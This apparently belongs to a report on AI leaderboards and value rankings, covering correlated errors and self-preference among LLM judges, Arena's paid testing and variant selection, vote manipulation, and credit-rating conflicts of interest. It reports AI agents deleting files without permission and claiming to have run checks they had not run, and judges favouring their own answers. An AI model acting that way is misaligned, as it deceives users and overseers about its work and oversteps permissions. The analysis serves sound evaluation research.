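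Some of these effects shrank or reversed when the instructions were in Polish or Chinese, and three reviewers are too few to establish a general rule. The experiment still supports EigenBench's practice of hiding names from judges, though hiding names does not remove judges' preferences for style.

### Shared mistakes

AI judges that don't favour any model can still make the same errors as each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, this happened about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choices.

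Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. After Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors, more accurate pairs of models still shared more of their mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated link.

Kim and colleagues then used single models as the answer key for marking others. Such a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes and rejects right answers to questions it got wrong. The judges therefore overrated weaker models, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones. This may help explain why EigenBench's ranking on science questions was wrong mainly among the best models.

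Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. After the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy, the correlations between marks and similarity to the judge still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had done worse on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 per cent right, compared with 51 per cent for the Llama model). The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

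### How many judges a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics turns shared errors into an effective number of judges. Suppose there are n judges, a single judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average of their verdicts then has an error variance of

σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

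effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Fifteen judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 provide only as much information as 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 15/8, or about 1.9, independent judges. A hundred such judges are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and adding more can never raise this number above 1/r, which is 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r, the correlation between judges' errors, for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each already labelled by 100 people. The errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine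 agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Kohli also found that asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. EigenBench asks judges to write reflections because this reduces their bias towards answers in a particular position, but it may also make their remaining errors more alike.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better.

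| Test | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 general pairs | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| 300 safety pairs | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |

On the safety pairs, the vote of three leading models from three companies did slightly worse than the average of the three judging alone. Judging these pairs is closer to ranking values than judging trivia or grammar is. The judges were less accurate on the safety pairs than on trivia or grammar, and about as dependent on one another.

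A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a better verdict. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open ones, the effective number on the general pairs rose to 3.83, but their vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the vote of the three leading models. The formula describes how much random error averaging removes, so a varied panel of poor judges can still give poor verdicts.

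Shared errors also make a leaderboard look more precise than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared systems using two tests, one that counted every vote as independent and one that counted each pair of answers once. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference between the two systems.

People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which is still roughly twice the value of the nine models. In a value ranking, an organiser can't calculate r from the models' votes alone, because identifying errors requires knowing the right answers. Judges might agree because they share an insight or because they share a mistake, and the organiser would need a set of trusted human verdicts to estimate how much of each there is.

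### Peer scores that track right answers

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for peer judging. Twelve models answered questions and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the correlation between a model's average score from its peers and its true accuracy was 0.904, compared with 0.538 for the scores that models gave themselves. On 611 school mathematics problems, the correlation for peer scores was 0.873.

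With only twelve models, the correlations are uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.69 to 0.97 for the peer scores and about −0.05 to 0.85 for the self-scores. Margalit and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions are public and may have been in the models' training data. Still, even a correlation of 0.69 is fairly strong, and it is hard to explain if the peer scores are uninformative.

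A panel with many shared errors can still rank models well if its errors affect every candidate alike. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens. Suppose a judge marks each answer as good or bad, and passes 80 per cent of the good answers and 30 per cent of the bad ones. A model with 60 per cent good answers would have 60 per cent of its answers passed, and a model with 50 per cent good answers would have 55 per cent passed. The second score is five points too high, but the order is right. The order stays right at any error rates, as long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones and has the same error rates for every model.

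Favouritism violates that condition. If the judge passes 90 per cent of the second model's good answers and 40 per cent of its bad ones, that model's pass rate rises to 65 per cent and it ranks first. Vossler and colleagues prove that the true order is still recoverable when judges are inconsistent only about their own answers, given at least two such judges and four candidates. The proof doesn't cover judges that also favour models related to them or trained on their outputs.

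With three or more grades, the guarantee no longer holds, even with unlimited data. One model might get many top and bottom grades while another gets mostly middle ones. Which model is better depends on how often the judge gives a middle grade to an answer that deserves a top one, and no one can work that out from the grades alone. EigenBench compares answers instead of grading them, so these theorems don't apply to it directly, but its scores also depend on judges treating the candidates alike.

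### From right answers to values

Like EigenBench's science test, these tests favour peer judging, because a model that knows a fact can recognise it in another model's answer. Most judgements of kindness do not depend on such a fact, so judges may agree because they share a preference for warm phrasing or long apologies. The strong results on TruthfulQA and mathematics are therefore weak evidence of how well the same judges would rank values.

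Moral surveys offer a partial test of AI judges. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models to predict how acceptable people in different countries find various behaviours, and had the models check one another's reasoning. Models whose reasoning won more approval from their peers also matched the World Values Survey more closely, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation was 0.39 on a Pew Research Center survey, which could be due to chance given that there were only 20 models.

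The models' predictions also fitted Western regions better than others, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.61 respectively. A vote among the models would not expose a bias that most of them share. Even this test has right answers of a sort, since the models were predicting what people believe, so it doesn't show whether models can identify which of their peers behaves well.

Results on open-ended work are weaker still. Agents-as-Peers reports a correlation of 0.520 between the peer scores and one team member's ratings of 540 answers to questions that the models had written themselves. Part of the drop from 0.904 is expected, because ratings of single answers are noisier than averages over hundreds. But ratings from a single member of the research team are weak evidence that peers judge such answers well.

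*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. A model that guessed would reach 60 per cent about one time in 25, and the best of several guessing models would reach it more often. In November 2026, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reran the test with newer models. Astra scored below chance and two others scored near it, so general progress in AI had not brought visible progress on this task.

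Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found something similar when six leading models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments. The models' first choices matched the most valued experiment more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that they did better than always picking the experiment the model had written first. Judging research differs from judging character, but both require weighing several qualities without an answer key.

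### Technical remedies

The simplest remedy for favouritism is to ignore each model's votes on itself, and the gap between 0.904 and 0.538 in Agents-as-Peers supports it. Vossler and colleagues go further and bar judges from assessing models in their own family. Neither rule stops a model from marking down its closest rivals, as Margalit and colleagues point out. They also don't stop a judge from favouring a model trained on its outputs and sold under another brand.

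**Learning which judges to trust.** *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* gives each judge k a reliability γ_k and each model i a quality s_i. The chance that judge k prefers model i to model j is

1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k (s_i − s_j))).

A judge with γ near zero votes almost at random, and its votes get little weight. On data from Chatbot Arena, the weighting raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. This is a real gain, though the unweighted ranking was already close to the human one.

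The method estimates each judge's reliability from the votes, so it gives more weight to judges that agree with the consensus. If most of a panel mistook flattery for kindness, a judge that correctly told them apart would be rated unreliable and lose its influence. Reweighting can remove a noisy judge's influence, but it can't add an opinion that no judge on the panel holds. Kohli tested three other ways of combining votes, two of which used the right answers to set the weights. The stable methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

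**Rewording answers.** If judges recognise their own style, an organiser could disguise it. In one experiment on reading comprehension, researchers replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms. The judge then chose its own wrong answer less often, and overall accuracy rose for six of nine models. But when the judge first paraphrased the rival's answer into its own style, it favoured its own wrong answers more. Since the two answers now had a similar style, it apparently chose the one it agreed with. Heavy rewording would also suit value rankings poorly, because the tone of an answer is often part of what makes it kind or unkind.

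**Capping a developer's share.** An organiser could also limit each developer's share of the vote, however many models it enters. In the earlier example with four invented models, C and D come from one developer and overtake A by favouring each other. If each of the three developers instead had a third of the votes, A would score 1522, B 1500, and C and D 1488 each, so A would lead again.

None of the experiments described here tests such a cap directly. In Awuni and colleagues' comparison, 18.5 per cent of outcomes changed, which suggests that balancing families would affect the results, but not that it would make them more accurate. Kohli came closest to testing a cap by keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families. This reduced the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The most strongly correlated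 pair in the full panel was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. A cap would make it harder for a developer to vote its own models up the ranking, but it probably wouldn't make the panel's judgements much more independent.

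## Arena: a leaderboard paid for by companies it ranks

Arena's main leaderboards rank models by people's votes, so an AI judge's bias toward its own answers can't raise a model's rank. Arena's problems have more to do with what developers can do before they release a model, and with the company's income, which comes from selling tests to developers and other businesses.

### From votes to ranks

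A visitor to Arena's website types a request, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, then learns which models wrote them. Visitors write their own requests, so no developer can train a model on a fixed list of questions and answers. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes this as the platform's way to avoid "data contamination", where a model has already seen the answers to a test.

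Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a simpler relative of the one in EigenBench. If two models have scores R_i and R_j, the chance that the first one wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57 per cent of the votes between them, and a 100-point lead raises that to about 64 per cent. These scores are relative too, since adding the same number to all of them leaves those percentages unchanged.

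Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" next to each model's rank. The spread gives the best and worst places the model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores. Suppose models A, B and C score 1500, 1495 and 1480, each give or take six points. A and B then both have a spread of 1 to 2, and C is third. A buyer who looks only at the rank would prefer A to B, even though their scores are too close to show which is better.

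A vote records which answer a visitor liked, and people can like a confident answer that is wrong. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account.

### From student project to business

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang were doctoral students at Berkeley when Chatbot Arena began in 2023. According to Contrary Research, they founded the company LMArena in 2025 with Ion Stoica, also from Berkeley's machine-learning community. It raised $100 million that May and launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, in September. Reuters reported on 6 January 2026 that the company had raised a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, about three times its valuation eight months earlier. It shortened its name to Arena later that month. By 29 June, its paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena,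 the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

Customers pay Arena, based on how much they use it, to test models on its users. Sacra, which researches private companies, says a developer can test unreleased versions with real requests on the same platform that produces the public leaderboard.

Arena says in its defence that public listing is free and that nobody can pay to have a model added or removed. Its published rules partly support this. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the version of the rules in force by October 2026, nobody can pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score regardless. A developer can still get a model taken off the list by closing public access to it within 30 days, but few companies would withdraw a new product to hide a poor rank, so this loophole probably matters little.

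The arrangement is therefore milder than a plain issuer-pays model, but a developer with money can buy more practice with the people whose votes decide the public ranking. Some university rankers similarly sell advice to the universities they rank.

Arena also has a financial incentive to keep its customers happy, since one that spent $10 million a year would provide a tenth of its revenue at the June rate. This is not evidence that anyone at Arena has acted on that incentive. Some of the ranked companies are evidently customers, because LMArena's January 2026 funding announcement, *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, credits part of the company's growth to demand from AI labs. Checking for favouritism would require comparing the scores with a list of customers that included dates and amounts. The announcement names eight investors but no customers.

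The eight investors include the University of California's investment office and several venture capital firms. None of them develops a leading model, but at least two have also backed companies that Arena ranks. Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz led one for Mistral in 2023.

### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best-known criticism of the leaderboard, came out before the paid product. Singh and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's public records and data they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased variants under code names, then released one and left the other scores unpublished. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied.

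Their second complaint was that developers received unequal amounts of data from Arena. Each vote comes with a real request and two answers, which a developer can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7 per cent combined. Large developers had more models on the site, and Arena showed leading models to visitors more often. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

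The paper also has a conflict of interest. Its researchers came from Cohere as well as from Stanford, MIT and other universities, as 404 Media noted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Cohere develops models that compete on the leaderboard. This conflict is a reason to check the paper's numbers, and both sides have published enough data to allow some checking.

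### How much luck can add

Suppose that a developer tests n variants that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The developer keeps the variant with the highest score, which on average lies

a_n × σ

above the true value. For noise that follows a bell curve, a_n is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. So the best of 27 identical models will, on average, look two standard deviations better than it is.

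For a model that wins about half of its contests against opponents whose scores are known precisely, σ is roughly 347/√v points after v votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's rules, and about 6 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants | Average gain after 1,000 votes each | Average gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
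| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

A gain of 22 points would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equal rival from 50 to about 53 per cent. This is a small difference in quality, but it could move a model up several places where several models are within a few points of each other.

Testing many variants and publishing one result is a form of rating shopping, which bond issuers practise when they approach several credit rating agencies and use the most favourable rating. It could also distort a value ranking. A developer could run 27 versions of a model through a noisy kindness test, release the top scorer and truthfully quote its score.

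### The reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company promised some changes and disputed most of the main claims.

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer with ten variants and found a gain of about 100 points. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points. LMArena's argument is more convincing for gains that come from luck. Its estimate is close to the 14 points in the table, which overstates the noise because it ignores ties. To gain 100 points from ten variants, a developer would need scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck would produce that much spread only if each variant had received about 30 votes.

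**Identical models with different scores.** The researchers also entered the same model twice under different names. LMArena cites one pair of scores from these trials, 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points, and says the gap is statistical noise. It is, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who may discard the lower score benefits from that noise. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 24 points too high.

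LMArena's stronger argument is that the gain fades after release, as new voters judge the model. If a lucky variant starts with 1,000 votes and a score 22 points too high, another 2,000 votes reduce the error to about seven points, and another 9,000 reduce it to about two. But by then the company has already quoted the early score in its launch announcement.

LMArena adds that any larger boost has to come from a substantially better model, and this is where the two sides disagree. A developer's variants usually differ, and voters like some more than others. If the developer picks the one voters like most, fresh votes will confirm the gain, whether or not the model is more useful or honest.

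Llama 4 shows how large that gain can be. Meta's entry reached second place in April 2025, but the version that Meta released to the public later ranked around 32nd, a drop far larger than luck would explain. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests.

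LMArena said that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025. It promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier wording was unclear. Even under equal rules, a company that can afford to train 27 variants benefits more than one that can afford two.

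The paper put the share of open-source models at 8.8 per cent. LMArena put it at 40.9 per cent because it also counted models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public. LMArena's count is more useful for judging whether downloadable models are well represented.

**Training on Arena data.** Arena's data can evidently help a model climb Arena's rankings, at least for images. In October 2026 Arena published its own research, in which an image model rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard after being trained on five million Arena votes with a method that also used explicit criteria. The earlier gain of 112 per cent came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so LMArena said that it didn't apply to the live leaderboard, which was a fair objection in 2025.

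In an earlier response on social media, Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thought this missed the main point. The rule stops a company from advertising one variant's score while selling another, but the company can still test dozens of variants and release the top scorer.

### What changed in the rules

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. It also promised to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the label, now "preliminary", to any model that had gone through anonymous testing, however many variants its developer had tried. This closes a gap in the old rule, which exempted developers who tested ten or fewer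 models, even though the best of ten already gains 17 points after 1,000 votes. The newer rule requires "enough" fresh votes but gives no number.

The rules also require a developer that lists a model before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. This requirement addresses what happened with Llama 4. The April rules included a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt for their public models, but the October version dropped it. The change matters because a system prompt can alter a model's character more than switching models does.

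Private testing continues. Arena still shares the results only with the developer, along with conversation data to help improve the model. At least 20 per cent of contests must be between public models, so up to 80 per cent may include an unreleased one. The rules don't require a developer or Arena to publish how many variants came before a listed model. With that number, a reader could use the table above to estimate how much of a new score may be luck. Arena could also remove the luck altogether by counting only votes cast after release, though developers would wait longer for a score. Neither publishing the number nor counting only later votes would stop developers from selecting variants for charm.

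### Organised voting

Outsiders can also try to shift a ranking by voting dishonestly. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (ICML 2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because a determined voter can often tell from an answer which model wrote it and then consistently vote for or against that model. In an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena without strong defences, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change a model's position.

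Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026, but a new model may enter the list with little more than 1,000, so a few hundred false votes could greatly affect its ranking.

Some of the leaderboard's developers worked on the study, and several of the defences were already in place, including limits on how fast one person can vote, checks that the voter is human, and statistical tests for accounts whose votes differ suspiciously from everyone else's. The paper also recommends that voters log in. These measures make an attack harder but not impossible, and a login requirement may discourage honest voters too. In a ranking of values, the statistical tests may also mistake a sincere minority with unusual views for manipulators.

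### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena launched a value ranking of its own, the Arena Alignment Index. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for real work. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists three things that it measures:

- unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission
- false attribution, which presumably means crediting a statement or an instruction to a source that it didn't come from
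- deceptive completion, where an agent presents work as finished when it isn't.

Arena reported that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers and that newer generations generally did better. Even leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks they had not run.

The index is based on what agents did for Arena's users, not on models ranking one another. It therefore has none of EigenBench's circular weighting, and a developer can't raise its models' scores by entering more of them as judges. The index also has a narrower scope. Whether an agent deleted a file without permission is largely a question of fact, unlike whether it was kind.

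The sessions come from Agent Mode, which Arena opened in June 2026. Users bring their own tasks, and Arena assigns the model at random, so over many sessions each model should get a similar mix of work. This is a strength because if users chose their own models, careful professionals might favour one and impatient beginners another, and the scores would partly reflect the users.

Even with random assignment, a model that takes on long jobs has more chances to overstep than one that gives up early, so counting failures per session may make the second model look better than it is. An auditor would also want the number of failures per action.

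Agent Arena, the general leaderboard built on the same sessions, scores each model by subtracting the pool's average result from the model's own. Such scores would not show a decline shared by all the models, so a buyer should ask for the failure rates behind an alignment index.

The 90,000 sessions cover 27 models, an average of about 3,300 each. If a model took unauthorised actions in 1 per cent of its sessions, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.3 per cent, which is precise enough to separate good models from poor ones. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would have about a 70 per cent chance of not appearing in a model's 3,300 sessions.

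Someone or something also has to decide which sessions count as failures. At five minutes a session, reading all 90,000 would take one person 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Users can't easily flag deception, because those who are deceived don't notice it. Software, most likely another AI model, presumably does most of the flagging. That calls for caution, because Arena's own research from September 2026 found that AI judges chose their own responses 70 per cent more often than people did.

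Errors in flagging matter more when failures are rare. Suppose model A deceives users in 1 per cent of sessions and model B in 2 per cent, and the flagging system catches 95 per cent of deceptions but also flags 2 per cent of honest sessions. A's measured rate is then 2.9 per cent and B's 3.9 per cent. Two-thirds of the flags against A are false, and B appears to deceive only about a third more often than A when it actually does so twice as often. If A's style led the system to flag 3 per cent of its honest sessions, A's measured rate would rise slightly above B's. Independent reviewers could catch this by reading a random sample of each model's flagged and unflagged sessions without knowing which model produced them.

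Arena pays for the index and earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers. Counting deleted files leaves less room for favouritism than grading character would, but the company still chooses which behaviours to count, how to weight them and when to change the method. It has already revised the related Agent Arena method once, in November 2026. A change made for good technical reasons could still benefit a customer, and an outsider would struggle to tell it from a favour. If Arena announced each change before calculating its effect on the ranks, and published scores under both the old and new methods, an auditor could at least see who gained.

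## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Arena sells tests to some of the companies it ranks. Credit rating agencies go further and charge borrowers for rating their debt. The largest agencies have done so since the 1970s, and the mortgage securities they rated before 2008 are probably the best-documented case of buyers relying on ratings that the sellers had paid for.

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On the scale used by Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, AAA is the top grade, and BBB- or higher counts as "investment grade". Moody's, the third large agency, writes the same steps slightly differently. It also publishes a table of expected losses for each grade, which Ospina and Uhlig (2018) used in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* to check ratings against results. By that table, an investor should expect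 to lose about $55 over ten years on $1 million of AAA securities, and about $33,500 on the same amount of BBB- securities. A rating therefore implies both an order (AAA is safer than BBB) and a level (AAA debt hardly ever loses money), while a value ranking usually implies only an order.

### Who paid, and what the law required

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book that graded railroad bonds. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it. Public information explained most of the grades, and no law required investors to use them, so a simple grade from an outsider seems to have been persuasive on its own.

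For decades investors paid for ratings by buying manuals or subscriptions. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed for corporate bonds in July 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. The change had the benefit of letting everyone see the ratings for free, but the agencies' customers were now the issuers, who wanted high grades.

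US bank regulators had consulted ratings since the 1930s (Bradshaw 2020, *Credit Rating Agencies*). In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, gave legal force to the ratings of agencies it recognised. It let brokers hold less capital (their own money to absorb losses) if they held bonds that those agencies rated highly. Other regulators wrote similar rules for banks, insurers and money market funds.

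Rules that bar some investors from buying unrated securities give rating agencies what the legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls a "regulatory license". Issuers pay for a rating partly to reach those investors, and that part of the rating's value doesn't depend on its accuracy. A public body that admitted only highly ranked AI models to its tenders would give the ranking's publisher a similar license.

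### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

To make a mortgage security, a bank buys several thousand home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a $100 million pool has a bottom tranche of $5 million, a middle one of $15 million and a top one of $80 million. The bottom tranche absorbs the first $5 million of losses and the middle tranche the next $15 million. If the bank recovers half of each failed loan by selling the house, borrowers who owe 40 per cent of the pool must default before the top tranche loses anything. A pool of risky loans can therefore support a large AAA tranche. In Ospina and Uhlig's data on mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee, almost 87 per cent by value were initially rated AAA.

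The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks bought them from many deals, pooled them and cut the pool into new tranches. This product is called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and rating agencies rated most of it AAA too.

The safety of a CDO depends heavily on whether the tranches it holds fail together. For example, a CDO might hold ten BBB tranches, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing, and its top slice might lose money only if at least four of them fail. The chance of that is about one in 1,000 if the tranches fail independently, but one in 20 if all ten always fail together. A national fall in house prices can make them fail together, so a AAA grade for the top slice rested largely on the assumption that no such fall would come.

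### What changed when issuers paid

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain this, because it should have moved both agencies' ratings.

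S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest, at 1974 prices. The ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. A conflict of interest is the most likely explanation, because a general loosening of S&P's standards would have raised its other ratings too.

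The comparison measures S&P's ratings against Moody's, so it can't show which agency was right before 1974. A fifth of a category is also a small shift. Corporate bonds were familiar and had long default records, so an agency that rated them far too generously would have been easy to catch. CDOs had short records and complicated structures, which gave the agencies more discretion.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined how one of the three large rating agencies used its discretion to depart from its own model, which calculated how much of each CDO qualified for AAA. They had the agency's data, including the model's output, on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. In 84 per cent of cases, according to the 2009 version of the study, the agency made the AAA tranche larger than the model's figure, and across all the CDOs the adjustments added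 an average of 12.1 percentage points.

The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the weakest deals. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, 42.6 per cent of the CDO qualified for AAA, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4 per cent. For the fifth with the largest share, 85.3 per cent of the CDO received AAA, with essentially no adjustment. The adjustments therefore hid much of the difference between deals in the model's results.

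Adjustments can be justified, since an analyst's judgement can improve on a formula. But Griffin and Tang checked several good reasons for an upward adjustment, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, and found that these didn't explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, so the agency's judgement had made its ratings less accurate. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had kept to its own model and default standards, a difference worth about $94 million per CDO.

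None of this proves that the analysts were trying to please customers. The SEC examined more than two million of the agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including one from an analyst who wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But pressure from customers can influence ratings without anyone writing it down, and it explains the direction of the adjustments better than random error does.

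An auditor of a value ranking could run the same kind of check if the organiser disclosed both the score the formula produced for each model and the score it published. Large differences in the same direction would be a warning, even if each had a plausible reason.

The banks could also use the agencies' rating software for free, so they often knew the likely grade before asking for a rating and could redesign a deal until it barely qualified for the grade they wanted. Griffin and Tang note that CDOs were often right at the edge of a grade. AI developers could similarly run the published method of a public value ranking on their own models and adjust the models until they scored high enough. Publishing the method still helps outsiders find mistakes in it, but the organiser would do well to keep the test scenarios private.

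### Choosing among raters

If a bank and an agency couldn't agree on a CDO's rating, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. This practice, called rating shopping, inflates ratings even when every agency is honest.

Suppose each of three agencies wrongly passes a bad bond one time in five, and their errors are independent. If the issuer needs only one pass and can choose which agency's verdict to publish, the bond fails only when all three reject it. That happens about 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the bad bond passes about 49 per cent of the time. The result would differ if the issuer needed more than one pass or if the agencies tended to make the same mistakes.

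| What the issuer needs | Chance that a bad bond qualifies, independent errors | Same chance, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| A pass from one agency, chosen in advance | 20% | 20% |
| A pass from any one of the three | 49% | 20% |
| Passes from at least two of the three | 10% | 20% |
| Passes from all three | 1% | 20% |

If one bond in ten is bad and every good bond passes, 2.2 per cent of the bonds that pass are bad when the issuer must choose an agency in advance, compared with 5.1 per cent when it may shop among agencies. An investor who sees only the published pass can't tell which rule applied.

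Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, built a model in which each agency honestly reports an imprecise estimate, issuers publish the most favourable one, and investors don't allow for the selection. Issuers gain more from shopping when a security is complicated, because the agencies' estimates differ more than they do for a simple bond. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, so doubling the disagreement doubles the inflation. A developer that picks the best of 27 variants on Arena gains in the same way. In the model, issuers also have a reason to make their securities more complicated than they need to be.

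This result is worrying for rankings of broad values such as kindness, because testers are likely to disagree about them. A developer would gain more by quoting the best of several kindness rankings than by quoting the best of several counts of the files a model deleted.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, dropped the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model an agency weighs the fee for a good rating against the damage to its reputation if the security later fails. Put simply, inflating a rating pays when

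fee > chance of exposure × value of the business the agency would then lose.

If an agency can earn a $1 million fee by inflating a rating but would lose $20 million of future business if exposed, a 10 per cent chance of exposure makes the expected loss $2 million, so honesty is more profitable. At a 3 per cent chance, the expected loss falls to $600,000 and inflating the rating becomes profitable. Bolton and colleagues argue that inflation is more likely in a boom, when few borrowers default and more investors accept ratings at face value. They also find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a single one, because issuers can take their business to the other agency.

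No default ever exposes a wrong value ranking, so the organiser's fear of losing its reputation would probably be a weak safeguard.

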